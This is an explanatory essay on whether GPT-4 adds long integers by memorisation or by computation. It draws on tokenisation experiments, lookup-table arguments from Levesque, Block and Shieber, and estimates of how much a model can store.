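# Can memorisation explain how GPT-4 adds large integers?

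## GPT-4, long sums and what memorisation could mean

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained to predict text, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Suppose a user types 4837926150 + 3519748264 and asks for only the answer, which is 8357674414. In tests, GPT-4 correctly answered most sums of nearly this length. It could do so in several ways. It might have stored this exact sum, or it might combine many small sums it has stored. It might apply many rough rules that happen to agree on the digits, or it might carry out addition as a pocket calculator does. People debate whether these possibilities count as "memorisation" or "computation", and some of the disagreement is about what those words mean.

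### How GPT-4 reads and writes a number

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a network that learned to predict the next token in a document. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of a word. During training, the network reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training software then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The parameters hold everything the model has learned, and GPT-4 has no separate file of documents or sums to consult.

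When a user asks a question, the parameters no longer change. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so a four-token answer takes four forward passes.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "2 + 2 = 4" into seven tokens, because some of the spaces count separately. Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts* that the tokeniser has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all, and cuts longer numbers into chunks of three starting from the left. In their example, 8302080 + 3529456, GPT-4 receives the first number as 830, 208, 0 and the second as 352, 945, 6.

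People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080, so that each group always means millions, thousands or units. Chunks cut from the left have no fixed meaning. The chunk 830 stands for 8,300,000 in this seven-digit number but for 8,300,000,000 in a ten-digit one. *IGC* (2025) describes adding a calculator to the open model Llama 3.1, which also cuts numbers from the left. The paper points out that the model needs the length of the whole number to find which chunk holds, say, the thousands digit, and that this makes the relation between chunks and place values harder to learn.

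In the seven-digit example, the answer, 11831536, is also one digit longer than the operands, so its chunks (118, 315, 36) do not line up with theirs. Singh and Strouse tested how much the grouping of digits matters by adding commas to the numbers, which forces the tokeniser to group from the right. On random sums with operands of seven to nine digits, and with eight solved examples in the prompt, the commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. In GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, unusual separators such as # worked about as well as commas, so the gain does not seem to come from the familiarity of commas in numbers.

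In the opening sum the chunks do line up, because the operands and the answer all have ten digits:

| | 1st chunk | 2nd chunk | 3rd chunk | 4th chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 483 | 792 | 615 | 0 |
| Second operand | 351 | 974 | 826 | 4 |
| Total of the pair | 834 | 1766 | 1441 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 835 | 767 | 441 | 4 |

The first chunk of the answer is 835, not 834, because the second pair sums to more than 999 and carries a 1 to the left. A child adding on paper starts at the right, so the carry is already on the page when the child reaches the leading digits. GPT-4 writes the leading chunk first. Both operands are in the prompt, but the network has to work out the carry within the forward pass that produces 835. If the second pair had summed to exactly 999, the carry would have depended on the third pair, and so on down the number.

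A February 2024 blog post, *LLMs can dream of electric sheep, but can they add?*, shows GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, missing a carry in the sum 528216453043329 + 470786533633379. The leading chunks, 528 and 470, make 998, and a carry from the next pair should turn that into 999. The model gave 998 a probability of 98.55% and 999 a probability of 1.45%, wrote 998, and then got every remaining chunk right. The post concludes that the model has no idea what the carry is. That is too strong as a general claim, because a model that always ignored carries could hardly have scored 98.9% on the sums with commas.

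### What OpenAI has disclosed, and what still runs

OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training text included public internet data and data licensed from other companies. In its report on the model, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, the computing power used in training and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Figures for GPT-4's size are therefore outsiders' estimates, and nobody outside the company can search the training text for a particular sum.

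The name GPT-4 also covers more than one model, so a result for one version may not hold for another. OpenAI issued versions in March and June 2023, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists GPT-4V, which takes images, in September and GPT-4 Turbo in November. GPT-4o uses a different tokeniser from GPT-4.

None of the models from 2023 is generally available any more. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*), though developers could still use it through the API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a model (Engadget, *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture*). OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists API shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the original March 2023 version and 23 October 2026 for the June version and GPT-4 Turbo. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that the October shutdown went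 ahead. Some versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remain, but OpenAI plans to end those on 14 January 2027. Readers therefore cannot test the opening sum on GPT-4 without a special arrangement with OpenAI, and the experiments of 2023 and 2024 will probably remain most of the evidence about this model.

### Direct answers, scratchpads and code

Claims that GPT-4 can or cannot add often run together three conditions that have little to do with one another.

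In the direct condition, the model writes only the answer. It gets one forward pass per chunk and cannot write down carries. The dispute about memorisation mainly concerns this condition.

A scratchpad is the working a model writes out before its final answer. For the opening sum it might begin with "0 + 4 = 4" and "5 + 6 = 11, carry 1". Each line becomes part of the text that later forward passes take in, so no single pass has to deal with more than a column or so. This makes the arithmetic easy, but the model can still fail in other ways. When *LLMs can dream of electric sheep, but can they add?* tried a scratchpad on two 64-digit numbers, GPT-4 Turbo skipped a digit of the second number in the fourth column and stopped after 27 columns. The post then used an ordinary program to feed the model one pair of digits at a time, along with the current carry. This setup correctly added two other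 64-digit numbers in 71 seconds. But the program tracked the position and the carry, so the model only had to supply facts like 7 + 6 + 1 = 14. There are 200 such facts, and a model that had memorised them all would have done just as well.

When the model uses code, it writes a line of a programming language and a computer runs it to do the addition. A correct sum obtained this way is evidence that the model can write a line of code. ChatGPT's paying subscribers got this option, called Code Interpreter, in July 2023, as Pastis (2023) reported in *Fortune*.

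Later products make it even harder to tell whether a model answered directly. OpenAI described o1-preview, introduced in September 2024, as one of a series of models that spend more time thinking before they respond, which amounts to a built-in scratchpad. A right answer from a current chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the model can add directly, unless the tester has made sure that it neither wrote out working nor ran code.

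### Four explanations of one answer

The most literal explanation is that GPT-4 stores a table of whole sums. On this account, the training text contained 4837926150 + 3519748264 = 8357674414 somewhere, and the parameters retain it verbatim. The standard objection is that two ten-digit numbers can make about 8 × 10¹⁹ different sums, far too many to store. In a looser version, the model matches the question to the most similar sum it has stored. But if that sum differed only in having 3519748263 as its second operand, the stored answer would be off by one, and the model would have to do some adding to correct it.

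A piece table stores the answers to small parts of a sum, and a separate procedure combines them. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early paper on networks that predict the output of short computer programs, described memorising every sum of two-digit numbers and treating a long addition as a series of short ones. For GPT-4 the natural pieces are three-digit chunks, which would need a table of a million pairs, or about half that if order does not matter. On the opening sum the table returns 834, 1766, 1441 and 4. Keeping the last three digits of each and joining them gives 8347664414, which is wrong in two places because this procedure ignores carries. A slightly better procedure adds one when the next pair to the right totals more than 999, which gets this sum right. It still fails when a carry has to pass through a pair that totals exactly 999. *Learning to Execute* predicted that schemes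 like this would score reasonably well while being far from correct.

Or the model might use a mixture of heuristics, rules that are right for some inputs, instead of a single procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls this a "bag of heuristics". One rule might favour answers between 8.3 and 8.4 billion when the operands are near 4.8 and 3.5 billion. Another might favour a leading chunk ending in 5 when the operands' leading chunks end in 3 and 1 and the chunks after them are large. Neither rule performs addition, but 835 is the only leading chunk that satisfies both. With enough overlapping rules, a model could get most sums right but would make mistakes where the rules were sparse or conflicted.

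The last candidate is a general algorithm, a procedure that gives the right sum for operands of any length, given enough memory. School addition is one example. It takes ten columns and five carries for the opening sum, and the same steps work for numbers of a thousand digits. GPT-4 would not have to work from right to left, as school addition does, and in the direct condition it could not write its answer in that order anyway.

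A piece table and a general algorithm are less distinct than they sound. School addition also relies on a memorised table, the hundred sums of single digits. It is general because its method of carrying works for numbers of any length.

### Who is disagreeing with whom

Everyone would call a whole-sum table memorisation. Many people use the same word for a piece table, and some use it for heuristics.

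Mario Antoine Aoun, a researcher in cognitive informatics, argued for memorisation in a 2024 comment in Communications of the ACM, *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models*. He wrote that a language model appears to add because "it has seen similar addition operations" in its training text. He predicted failure on 126541478975317 + 97631257998631, since numbers that long would hardly occur in any body of text. Whether this prediction follows depends on what "similar" means. If it means near-copies of the whole sum, Aoun is describing a whole-sum table with some loose matching, and the prediction follows. If it means sums that share the same chunks, he is describing a piece table, and the rarity of the full numbers hardly matters, because chunks such as 126 and 976 are common. A wrong answer to Aoun's sum would not show which he meant, since a piece table that loses carries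 would also get it wrong.

Singh and Strouse take the other side. They found that GPT-3.5's mistakes on one class of long sums followed a rigid pattern, and they took this as "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm" and as evidence against "fuzzy" matching to similar problems. They call the reasoning systematic but flawed, and do not say that the algorithm is general. Stored chunk sums with a faulty carry step would fit that description, and so would one reading of Aoun. The two sides disagree about whether whole sums are memorised, but it is unclear whether they disagree about memorised pieces.

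The web essay *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* begins with the hypothesis that the training text contained so many strings of arithmetic that GPT-4 could recite answers or use them as a base for guessing. GPT-4 then gets every test sum of two or three numbers between 812,300 and 812,400 right, and the essay ends by suggesting that the model does "actual symbolic reasoning at small scale". The results are hard to explain by recitation, but they are consistent with a piece table, which the opening hypothesis arguably already allowed for.

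Experiments on small models have the same ambiguity. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small networks on four-digit addition with some wrong answers mixed into the training data. The networks memorised the wrong answers through what the paper calls "outlier heuristics", which were built on top of the mechanism the networks used for correct addition.

*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) uses "memorisation" more narrowly. It replaced the true answers in a small model's training set with random ones, so that the model could learn the set only by storing it whole. The model needed 1,000 passes through the data to reach 87.8% accuracy, many more than it needed for real addition, and it got no better on questions it had not seen. The paper infers that the model had found a way to compute real sums. This is a good argument against a whole-sum table in that small model, but it does not rule out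 a piece table, because real sums have reusable pieces that random answers lack.

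## The argument that there are too many sums to store

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4 on scrambled answers, as *Arithmetic with Language Models* did with a small model. People who reject a whole-sum table in GPT-4 therefore argue from counting. For sums of two ten-digit numbers, the argument runs:

1. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such sums.
2. GPT-4 would get most of them right.
3. A system that answers from a table of whole sums gets a sum right only if the table contains that sum.
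4. GPT-4 has no room for a table that contains most of these sums.
5. So GPT-4 does not answer from a whole-sum table.
6. A system that gets most of the sums right without a whole-sum table must be adding.
7. So GPT-4 adds.

For premise 1, each operand can take 9 billion values, from 1,000,000,000 to 9,999,999,999, so there are 9 billion squared, or 8.1 × 10¹⁹, possible sums. Counting a + b and b + a as one sum roughly halves this figure, which makes no difference to the argument. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. The exception is a lucky guess, but these will be rare because the total of two ten-digit numbers can take about 18 billion values.

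The remaining premises need more support. Premise 2 is an inference from a sample, because nobody has tested GPT-4 on more than a tiny share of these sums. Premise 4 depends on how much GPT-4 can store. Premise 6 is the most doubtful, because a system that doesn't store whole sums could still be doing something that few people would call adding.

### Levesque's Summation Room

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, gives the fullest earlier version of the argument. Levesque was arguing against the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who cannot read Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. He follows the instructions to write replies in Chinese, and the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle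 concludes that a system can behave exactly as if it understood Chinese without understanding any.

Levesque thought everything depended on the book, and that nobody knew what a book for Chinese would have to look like. So he chose a task for which he could write the book himself. In his Summation Room, a person who does not know how to add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to pass back the total.

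Book A has ten billion chapters. Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second number, and so on. After twenty steps the person finds a single number, which is always the correct total, and copies it out. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding, and would not be adding even after memorising the whole book.

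But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰), so each atom would have to hold at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries. He also considers a smaller book, with 10²⁰ of the answers and the word "unknown" for everything else. If people draw their lists at random, the chance that this book has the answer for a given list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

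Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has a 10 × 10 table with the totals of all pairs of single digits, and four procedures that a reader can follow without knowing what a number is:

- PROC1 looks up two digits in the table and returns the two-digit entry, such as 12 for 9 and 3.
- PROC2 works one digit into a three-digit number by using PROC1 three times, once for each place.
- PROC3 goes down a column of digits and uses PROC2 to work each of them into a running total.
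- PROC4 takes the columns from right to left. After each column it writes down the last digit of the running total and starts the next column from the other two digits. After the leftmost column it writes down the whole total.

On a list of three two-digit numbers, 47 + 85 + 96, the procedures go through these running totals:

| Column | Start | After 1st digit | After 2nd digit | After 3rd digit | Written down |
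|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (7, 5, 6) | 000 | 007 | 012 | 018 | 8 |
| Left (4, 8, 9) | 001 | 005 | 013 | 022 | 022 |

The last step, adding 9 to 013, shows what PROC2 does. The table has 12 for 9 and 3, so the new last digit is 2, with 1 left over. The table has 02 for that 1 and the middle digit of 013, which is also 1, so the new middle digit is 2, with 0 left over. The table has 00 for that 0 and the leading 0, so the new total is 022. With the 8 from the right-hand column, the slip of paper reads 0228, which is correct, since 47 + 85 + 96 = 228. This sum took 18 lookups, and a full list of twenty ten-digit numbers takes 600.

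Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even someone who has never heard of addition. This seems right, since Book B is more or less what schools teach.

Levesque then varies the size of the table. Book D takes the columns two at a time and uses a 100 × 100 table, which is adding in base 100 instead of base 10. Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. The person goes down the list with a running total and consults the device once for each number. He counts this as adding too, in base 10¹⁰. So using a large memorised table does not by itself stop a procedure from being addition. GPT-4's tokeniser groups digits in threes, so a model that looked up the sums of pairs of these chunks would be working in base 1,000, between the bases of Books D and C.

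Levesque distinguishes Book B from Book A by how far each can be extended. Strictly speaking, a person with Book B can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. People say this person can add because one more page of instructions would extend the book to any list, with any number of digits. No similar change would extend Book A, which has a fixed number of pages and an answer on each.

Levesque then makes a concession that matters a good deal for GPT-4. Suppose the task is only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the person uses the device once and reads off the answer. He would not say that this person knows how to add, because a single lookup does not even hint at how to handle a longer list. And the device could exist. Levesque thought that 10²⁰ entries were at the limit of what people could build in 2009. (His count is slightly higher than 8.1 × 10¹⁹ because he allows numbers that begin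 with zeros.)

The dispute over GPT-4 is about sums of two numbers, which is the case Levesque conceded. His proof that a table cannot supply the answers relies on 10²⁰⁰ entries being too many to fit in the universe. The proof does not apply to sums of two ten-digit numbers, so anyone who wants to rule out a table for those has to show that it would not fit inside GPT-4 itself.

### Block's machine and the replies about size

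Book A follows a well-known example from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up every reply. Programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. The machine would pass a Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by typing to both, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

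Block guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test might need a hundred of them, so the list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He argued that the size did not matter because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could ever build it.

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted the logic and calculated how long such a machine could keep up a conversation if it had to fit inside the universe. Storing one bit in each of the smallest volumes that are physically meaningful would give at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could handle about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also counted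 the time signals need to cross the machine, which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a one-mile radius that stored a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds.

Shieber's limits are short because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. The number of possible sums also grows exponentially with the length of the operands. Adding a digit to both operands makes each entry in a table slightly longer but multiplies the number of entries by a hundred.

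Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, responded to Block's suggestion that clever tricks might shrink the machine to a practical size without making it any smarter. McDermott estimated that a judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different things at each turn. Over fifty turns, the number of entries in the table would have more than 17,000 digits, and he argued that no short list of tricks would noticeably reduce it.

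McDermott also questioned whether a machine that uses enough space-saving tricks is still a table. In one of his examples, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give, but a program with a register, which holds one word until it is needed, needs only one branch. This saves an enormous amount of space, but the program is no longer just looking up conversations.

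The carry in addition is a register of this kind. A machine that can hold a carry and move along the columns needs only 200 single-digit facts, instead of 8 × 10¹⁹ entries for ten-digit sums. But it is no longer a table of whole sums, so adding such mechanisms to defend the claim that GPT-4 uses a table changes the hypothesis.

Block's own defence does not help with GPT-4 either, because the dispute is about how a real program produced its answers. A table larger than the program cannot be the explanation, even if it is logically possible. The reply that such a table would be too large still appears in other arguments about language models. In June 2026 the blogger julianrdcosta used it against Erik Hoel in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*. Hoel had argued that no serious theory of consciousness could count models like GPT-4 as conscious.

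### How many right answers exclude a table

To apply the reply from size to a particular program, we need to know how much space a table takes up. The LessWrong post *Ruling out lookup tables* works this out for a black box, a program whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't. A table has to get longer with each input it covers, while a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs people try. So if people know the program's length, enough right answers will show that it is not a table.

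The post defines a lookup table as any program that stores a representation of each input and output and searches through them. The program may compress these representations, for example by replacing each entry with a short code word. It saves the most space by giving the shortest code words to the most frequent entries. The code words can only be so short, because the program has to tell where one ends and the next begins. If code word i is lᵢ bits long, the Kraft–McMillan inequality requires the sum of 2^(−lᵢ) over all distinct code words to be at most 1.

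Suppose the table has m entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and each distinct entry i occurs nᵢ times. If the code word for entry i is lᵢ bits long, the table takes Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. The smallest total the inequality allows is Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits, when lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ). If all the entries are different, this minimum is m log₂ m bits. For example, picking out one of eight different entries takes three bits, so a table of all eight takes at least 24 bits.

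In the post's example, a program one million bits long seems to append a thousand zeros to any string it receives. Setting N log₂ N equal to one million gives N as about 63,000 table entries. Half of these are inputs, so about 31,500 right answers are enough to rule out a table.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so the same calculation for GPT-4 has to assume one. If GPT-4 has a trillion parameters and each holds 3.6 bits, it can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, and N is about 10¹¹. A tester would then have to see about fifty billion correct sums before the bound excluded a table, which would take more than 1,500 years at one sum per second.

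The figure is rough, but other ways of counting give results of a similar size. A table that stores both operands and the total needs about 100 bits for each ten-digit sum, so the budget holds 36 billion sums. Book A stores only the totals, because the position on the page identifies the operands, and at 34 bits per total the budget holds about 106 billion. In the comments under *Ruling out lookup tables*, a reader describes a related case, a program that scrambles its input into a position in the table and never stores the input. That could roughly double the number of sums a tester has to try.

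No published test of GPT-4 comes near fifty billion sums. Given the bound alone, every correct sum anyone has seen from GPT-4 could have come from a table, so premise 4 is not yet enough for the argument. The argument still has to generalise from the sums people have tested to the sums they could have tested, most of which would not fit in the table.

### Why the test sums have to be random

The argument also assumes, though people rarely say so, that the testers drew their sums at random from all the sums of that length after training had ended. The contents of the table were therefore fixed before the draw and did not affect which sums were drawn. To get most of the test sums right, the table would have to contain most of the sums that the testers could have drawn.

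Shieber explains the step with a dartboard. Someone throws darts at random at a black board with a red patch, and three-quarters of them land on red. After four throws that could easily be luck, but after a hundred the patch almost certainly covers more than half of the board. Shieber calculates that a system that can answer less than half of all the questions has a probability below e^(−k/16) of answering at least 75% of k random questions correctly. With a hundred questions that bound is about 1 in 500, and with a thousand it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

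A table in GPT-4 would answer far fewer than half of these sums correctly. If GPT-4 could store fifty billion sums of two ten-digit numbers, a random one would be in the table about once in 1.6 billion tries. Even one right answer would be surprising, and a long run would be practically impossible. Singh and Strouse's random sums used shorter numbers, of seven to nine digits. But there are 8.1 × 10¹³ pairs of seven-digit numbers alone, and fifty billion stored sums would cover only about one in 1,600 of them. GPT-4's high accuracy on the random sums is therefore strong evidence against a table of whole sums, even though the test included only a tiny fraction of fifty billion sums.

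If the sums are not drawn at random, the same accuracy is very weak evidence against memorisation. A thousand ten-digit sums written out with their totals take up about 31 kilobytes. If a tester published such a list before OpenAI collected its training text, the model could have stored all of it. Sums that people make up are also a poor sample, because people like patterns such as 1234567890 + 9876543210, and patterned sums are more likely to appear in other people's text.

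Shieber also warns about what he calls the "cooked demo". A judge who asks only questions that the machine handles well can produce a perfect transcript, and someone who reads it later can't tell that the questions were selected. This matters for GPT-4 because readers can no longer test it on their own sums and have to rely on testers' descriptions of how they chose theirs. Results on a few hundred randomly generated sums, published with the code that generated them, are much stronger evidence than a screenshot of one impressive sum.

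### What remains after the whole-sum table

With random sampling added, the argument establishes step 5, that GPT-4 did not answer long sums from a table of whole sums. The first weak premise is premise 6, which says that the only alternative to such a table is adding.

An alternative to storing every full sum is to store a table of sums for shorter pieces of the numbers. The table's size depends on how many digits are in each piece. Every pair of pieces needs two answers, one for when a carry comes in from the right and one for when none does.

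| Piece | Base | Pairs | Entries with carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit (as in Book B) | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 digits (as in Book D) | 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 digits (GPT-4's chunks) | 1,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 10 digits (as in Book C) | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The totals in the three-digit table run from 0 to 1,999, so each takes 11 bits and the whole table takes less than three megabytes. That is under a hundred-thousandth of the assumed budget, so storage is no obstacle to a chunk table. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* points out that GPT-3's tokeniser does not split numbers into single digits either, so any addition algorithm GPT-3 learned probably does not work digit by digit.

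A program could also do a little computing and then look something up. Readers of *Ruling out lookup tables* asked about such programs, and the post's author agreed that there is a spectrum between computation and lookup. The author gave the example of a function that squares the last digit of a number. A program could compute the last digit and then find its square in a list of ten. The author counts this as really computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and works for every input. One commenter replied that almost all real programs mix algorithm and lookup, and that it matters more which algorithm a program uses. This seems right for GPT-4, because showing that it is not a lookup table rules out one extreme and leaves nearly every other kind of program possible.

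The argument also does not refute the popular view that language models only approximate arithmetic. A month before GPT-4 came out, Ted Chiang wrote in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) that GPT-3's statistical analysis of examples yields "a superficial approximation of the real thing, but no more than that". Like a calculator, a model that approximates addition does not need a table of whole sums, and a large enough collection of heuristics could be a very good approximation.

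Levesque responds to the piece table by arguing that combining memorised pieces is what addition is. People add by taking numbers apart, looking up small totals that they know by heart and putting the results together. He would call any procedure that does this without outside help addition, however odd it looked, provided it works for any list of numbers or needs only a trivial change to do so. He compares this with multiplication, where the school method for two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a very different method that takes only about n^1.585, and nobody denies that it is multiplication. By the same standard, working with three-digit chunks or writing the leading digits first would not mean that GPT-4 isn't adding.

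This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a memorised table of chunks is enough to disqualify GPT-4. But it holds only if the procedure works for any list. Levesque could assume that the Summation Room's totals were correct, whereas GPT-4 makes mistakes. A system that is right most of the time need not contain a procedure that works for every list, and the counting argument doesn't show that GPT-4 has one.

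Making the task longer is a weak check of the condition, because a model that really adds may become less accurate on longer sums, as a model that recites stored sums would. *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* tests GPT-4 on lists of 2 to 24 numbers and sensibly predicts that a model which recites stored sums should become less accurate as the sums get longer. But a model that adds and makes a slip in one addition out of a hundred will also get a list of 24 numbers right only about 79% of the time.

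Random sums of a fixed length are not much better for telling a general algorithm from a faulty one. Suppose a model uses a piece table and checks only the next pair of chunks for a carry. It fails when that pair totals exactly 999 and itself receives a carry. Two random chunks total 999 once in a thousand times, and they receive a carry about half the time. A sum of two ten-digit numbers has two places where this can happen, so the model would get about one random ten-digit sum in a thousand wrong. On numbers several thousand digits long it would be wrong more often than not, and by Levesque's standard it does not know how to add.

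## Comparing the number of sums with the model's storage and training text

The other weak premise, premise 4, is that GPT-4 has no room for a table of most ten-digit sums. This depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits each one can hold. The training text sets a second limit, because the model cannot have memorised a sum that the text did not contain. OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor the amount of training text, so both figures have to come from leaks.

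### What people have reported about GPT-4's size

The most detailed account came from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". In the free part of the article, they say only that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters and is sparse, meaning that each forward pass uses only some of them. The rest was paywalled but leaked by the next day. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Patel and Wong reported in the full article that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text and code. They also reported that most of the parameters are in 16 "experts", sub-networks of about 111 billion parameters each, and that two of these run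 on each forward pass.

Other reports mostly agree. The hacker George Hotz said in June 2023 that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The news site Semafor had earlier reported one trillion, but its journalist would not comment on the number's source or accuracy when The Decoder asked. In a March 2024 keynote, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) repeated the common guess that he meant GPT-4. These reports may all go back to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

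### How much one parameter can hold

A parameter is usually a 16-bit or 32-bit number, but a trained model does not use all of those bits to store facts. To measure how many it uses, researchers train small models on random data, because a model can reproduce random data only by storing it.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented people, each with a name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. These attributes together carry 47.6 bits on top of the name. In the paper's argument, N facts that could each take any of T values give Tᴺ possible datasets. A model that can learn any one of these datasets needs at least Tᴺ different parameter settings, which requires at least N log₂ T bits. The paper extends this bound to models that have learned the facts imperfectly, using the probability those models give to the right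 values.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on up to ten million of these biographies. The networks had between one million and half a billion parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

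In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token contained 11 bits of information and a string contained 704. After training, they calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings using the model's predictions. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a perfectly memorised string takes none. The amount the model has memorised is the number of bits in the strings minus the number needed to encode them with the model.

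The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets the amount memorised stopped rising, and Morris and colleagues took this plateau as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters it was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure used in the earlier calculation. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

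These constants depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the line was fitted to the results. All these models were also far smaller than GPT-4, which is reportedly 3,600 times the size of the largest model that Allen-Zhu and Li used for their main result, so applying any of the constants to GPT-4 is a long extrapolation.

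The sparse design probably reduces storage only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as these did. The relevant figure for storage is therefore GPT-4's total number of parameters.

### Sums, bits and tokens

At 3.6 bits each, 1.8 trillion parameters can store 6.5 × 10¹² bits. At 2 bits each, they can store 3.6 × 10¹², which happens to equal the budget assumed earlier for a trillion parameters. The table below uses the larger figure because it is more favourable to the memorisation explanation.

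There are 0.81 × 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers. They have about 1.8 × 10ⁿ different sums, so storing each answer takes log₂(1.8 × 10ⁿ) bits. This figure covers only the answers, as in Levesque's Book A.

For the training text, suppose OpenAI trained GPT-4 only on sums of the given length, written without spaces. Each sum takes one token for every chunk of up to three digits, plus one each for the plus sign, the equals sign and the line break. A seven-digit sum therefore takes at least 12 tokens.

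| Digits per operand | Possible sums | Bits for all the answers | Bits needed ÷ 6.5 × 10¹² available | Most sums in 13 trillion tokens | Sums in text ÷ possible sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 810,000 | 8.8 × 10⁶ | 0.000001 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.7 million |
| 5 | 8.1 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 180 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2.6 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.8 |
| 7 | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 300 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 0.013 |
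| 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 8.1 × 10³⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁴¹ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 40 | 8.1 × 10⁷⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁸² | 2 × 10⁶⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |

GPT-4's storage could hold more than 700,000 copies of a table of all three-digit sums. A table of all five-digit sums would take up 2% of the storage, and the training text could have contained each sum 180 times. So no number of correct answers to sums of this size can rule out memorisation.

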